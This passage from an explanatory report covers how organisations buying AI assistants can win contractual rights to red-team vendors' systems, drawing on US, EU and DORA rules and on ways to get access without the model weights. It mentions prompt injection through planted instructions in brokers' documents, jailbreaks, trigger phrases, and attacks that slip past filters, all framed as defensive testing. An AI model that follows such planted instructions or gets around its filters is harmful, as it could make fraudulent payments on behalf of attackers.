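US bank regulators have long expected banks to check the models they buy. In April 2026, they replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still describes validation by the bank or an outside party as important. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design and development data, and comparing its outputs with what later happened, much as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model.

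A bank could cite this guidance when buying a credit-scoring model but not an assistant like the insurer's, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also unenforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", a term the US government now uses for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. It has sections on testing and on vendors, but according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of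 Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. A bank can still tell a reluctant vendor that an examiner may ask about its testing.

A third document could weaken banks' position. In September, the regulators proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers of all kinds. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new text omits the list of points to consider when negotiating contracts. A small bank could show a vendor that list, which included the right to audit. The proposal also accepts that a bank may choose a technology firm that refuses site visits or withholds information, if other factors compensate. The regulators have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk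 Management Guidance* (2026) reports, so the 2023 guidance still stands.

### US federal purchasing

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. An agency that can't get the code, model or data must test another way, such as by sending queries and observing the outputs. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. Both apply to agencies rather than vendors, so an agency still has to obtain access through its contract.

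GSA, the purchasing agency that tested Grok, has proposed a standard clause for such contracts. It mainly protects government data, so it is a poor model for red-teaming terms, but it addresses the problem of needing permission from several firms. Under the June 2026 version, its requirements must pass down the whole supply chain to developers, operators and integrators that never signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A testing clause with the same reach would spare the insurer from collecting permission letters. GSA took comments on the proposal until 3 August.

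### The EU AI Act and the model clauses

The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to test it, document it and state how accurate and robust it is. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and report risks to the supplier. Article 25 also requires the supplier to agree in writing with the firms that provide its components on the information and technical access it needs from them, but none of these duties gives the user a right to attack the system.

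These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A buyer that signs a three-year contract today can require the vendor to comply from those dates. The claims assistant may never fall under these rules, because the Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, and this insurer sells home and motor cover.

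Public bodies in the EU can also use the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) as a template. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document rather than its official position. Private firms can adapt individual clauses, according to JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*.

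The template contains much of what the insurer wants. The supplier must test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, and hand over signed and dated test reports. An optional term gives the buyer real-time access to the system's logs. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any "substantial modification", interview its staff and visit its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for the remedy, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

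A buyer that wants to red-team would still have to fill some gaps in the template. The supplier does the testing, and the audit checks only whether the supplier has kept to the contract, so a supplier could argue that the buyer has no right to run jailbreaks. The template also doesn't require permission from the model developer or the cloud host. A "substantial modification" must be a change that the supplier did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A supplier could easily decide that a new system prompt or a scheduled model upgrade doesn't qualify, which is why the insurer's clause lists the changes by name.

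The EU model clauses also don't specify the required levels of accuracy and security. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on them "an empty shell" because it leaves everything to two annexes, one blank and the other nearly so. The Commission could hardly have set one accuracy level for every product, but a buyer without technical staff may leave the annexes as they are. A lighter template covers systems that are not high-risk, but Sanchez-Graells pointed out that its original version had no default terms on audits.

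| Rules | Whom they help | What they offer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Audit rights; threat-led tests for designated firms | Binding |
| US model risk guidance | Mainly large US banks | Validation of vendors' models, except generative and agentic AI | In effect, not enforceable |
| OCC framework | National banks | Points for examiners to consider on testing and vendors | In use, no new duties |
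| US third-party guidance | US banks and credit unions | Recognition of joint vendor reviews | Proposal, open for comment until 16 December |
| White House memoranda | US federal agencies | A duty to test high-impact AI | Issued in April 2025; addressed to agencies |
| GSA clause | Agencies that buy through GSA | Data duties that reach the model developer | Proposal; comments closed on 3 August |
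| AI Act, high-risk rules | Users of high-risk systems | Documentation, instructions and logs | Law, but applies only from December 2027 |
| EU model clauses | Public bodies, and firms that adapt them | A yearly audit and deadlines for remedies | Voluntary |

### Access without the weights

A vendor that will not hand over a model's weights, or does not have them, can still show a buyer a good deal.

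Records of tool calls are the easiest option for vendors to provide, because most already keep them to debug their own software. The insurer could use them to see which attacks only the permission check had stopped. The vendor has to separate one customer's records from another's and may want to redact its system prompt.

An endpoint without filters connects to the same model and system prompt with the guardrails switched off. Suppose that 2 of 200 attacks succeed against the finished product and 40 succeed without the filters. The product's failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who gets around the filters could succeed 20% of the time. The insurer would learn how heavily the product depends on its filters. The vendor needs the model developer's consent to provide this endpoint, and the developer may keep its own filters on. The endpoint also has to stay inside the test tenant, since anyone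 who got hold of it would have a less protected version of the product.

Under supervised testing, the insurer's testers visit the vendor's offices and work on the vendor's machines. They can read the system prompt and filter rules there and take notes but not copies. This suits material that the vendor considers secret. It is a poor way to measure a failure rate, because a visit of a few days allows only a limited number of attempts and the vendor's staff can watch every one. Both sides also pay for the staff time.

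An independent assessor can examine more of a system than the buyer can. The assessor signs a confidentiality agreement, examines whatever the vendor or developer will give access to, and reports to the buyer. This is the most realistic way for a buyer to learn anything about training data or weights, and so about faults such as planted trigger phrases. It is also the most expensive, but buyers can share the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that 20 buyers sharing a limited audit of a leading model developer would pay $15,000 to $30,000 each, and an audit of a small software vendor should cost less.

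Who hires the assessor also matters, because an assessor that depends on the vendor for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Under the European Commission's template, the buyer chooses and pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its effort. The buyer owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds that the supplier broke the contract, which gives suppliers a reason to fix breaches before the audit.

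| Access | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call logs | Attacks that the model obeyed but a later check stopped | Separating and redacting records |
| Endpoint without filters | How well the model resists on its own | The developer's consent; a riskier system to protect |
| Supervised testing | The system prompt and filter rules | Staff time; few attempts |
| Assessor's report | Possibly training data and weights | High fees; the buyer has to trust the assessor |

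### Vendors' objections

Vendors worry that a buyer's report will leak. An attack that works on one insurer's assistant probably works on those of the vendor's other customers, and the vendor may need weeks to fix them all. This risk justifies restricting the attack text to the vendor, the model developer and the testers, since only they need it. The case for restricting the finding itself is weak, because other insurers can act on it without knowing the attack's wording. For example, an insurer can lower its payment limit after learning that planted instructions in brokers' documents sometimes work.

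Cost is a more serious objection to testing rights than buyers may think. Suppose a vendor has 300 customers that each test every quarter, and an engineer spends two days on each report. The reports would take 2,400 days a year, or about 11 full-time engineers, and many would describe the same faults. The vendor could reasonably charge for this work or limit the number of tests. It could also reduce the work by arranging one shared test of the standard product. Customers would then only need to test their own files, permissions and settings.

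Vendors also have to protect their other customers. Heavy testing can slow a shared service, and an attack that breaks the separation between customers exposes people who never agreed to take part. A test tenant prevents most of this, but buyers can't use it to check whether that separation works.

For threat-led tests, DORA allows pooled testing when a supplier's participation would probably harm its service to customers outside DORA, or the confidentiality of their data. The firm and the supplier can then agree in writing that the supplier will hire an outside tester itself, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The test covers several financial firms, and one of them directs it, which keeps the supplier from choosing both the tester and the test.

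Firms not covered by DORA could copy this arrangement. Ten insurers that use the same claims assistant could nominate one to direct a yearly test and share the report. Each insurer should also keep some attacks to run itself, because the shared test would miss faults in any one insurer's settings, such as a raised payment limit.

### Who can get these terms

The GSA can propose duties for model developers it has no contract with because it buys for the whole US government. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have applied to all contracts for AI capabilities. After industry complained, the GSA narrowed the June version to contracts in which a large language model processes government data, though PilieroMazza (2026) considers the duties for those contracts more detailed and enforceable than before. *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule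 has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that contractors were still asking for changes in July.

Small banks rent the software that runs their accounts from a few large "core providers". US regulators have traditionally held each bank responsible for overseeing its suppliers, according to *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (Covington, 2025), a law firm's summary of an OCC inquiry into the difficulties this causes. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 regulators said core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them. The regulators proposed to supervise the providers more closely themselves. That may help a small bank more than another audit right would, since a bank that can't afford to change supplier can't easily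 enforce its audit rights.

Small buyers can also act together. The proposed US guidance on suppliers would recognise consortia that review vendors together. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) records that banks' trade groups have already discussed the subject with AI and cloud firms. A group of insurers could ask a model developer for one permission covering all its members, and hire one assessor. The group should take legal advice first, because competitors who negotiate together can break competition law, especially if they discuss prices.

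An insurer with no allies and little money should first seek written permission from the developer and the host, because testing without it can get the insurer's live service cut off. Next, it should seek records of tool requests, which cost the vendor little, and notice of changes. An assessor's report is less important than any of these.

If the vendor refuses even those terms, the insurer can buy less of the product. It could leave out the payment function, use the assistant to draft replies for handlers to check, and offer to buy the rest after its testers have tried to make the assistant pay a forged invoice.
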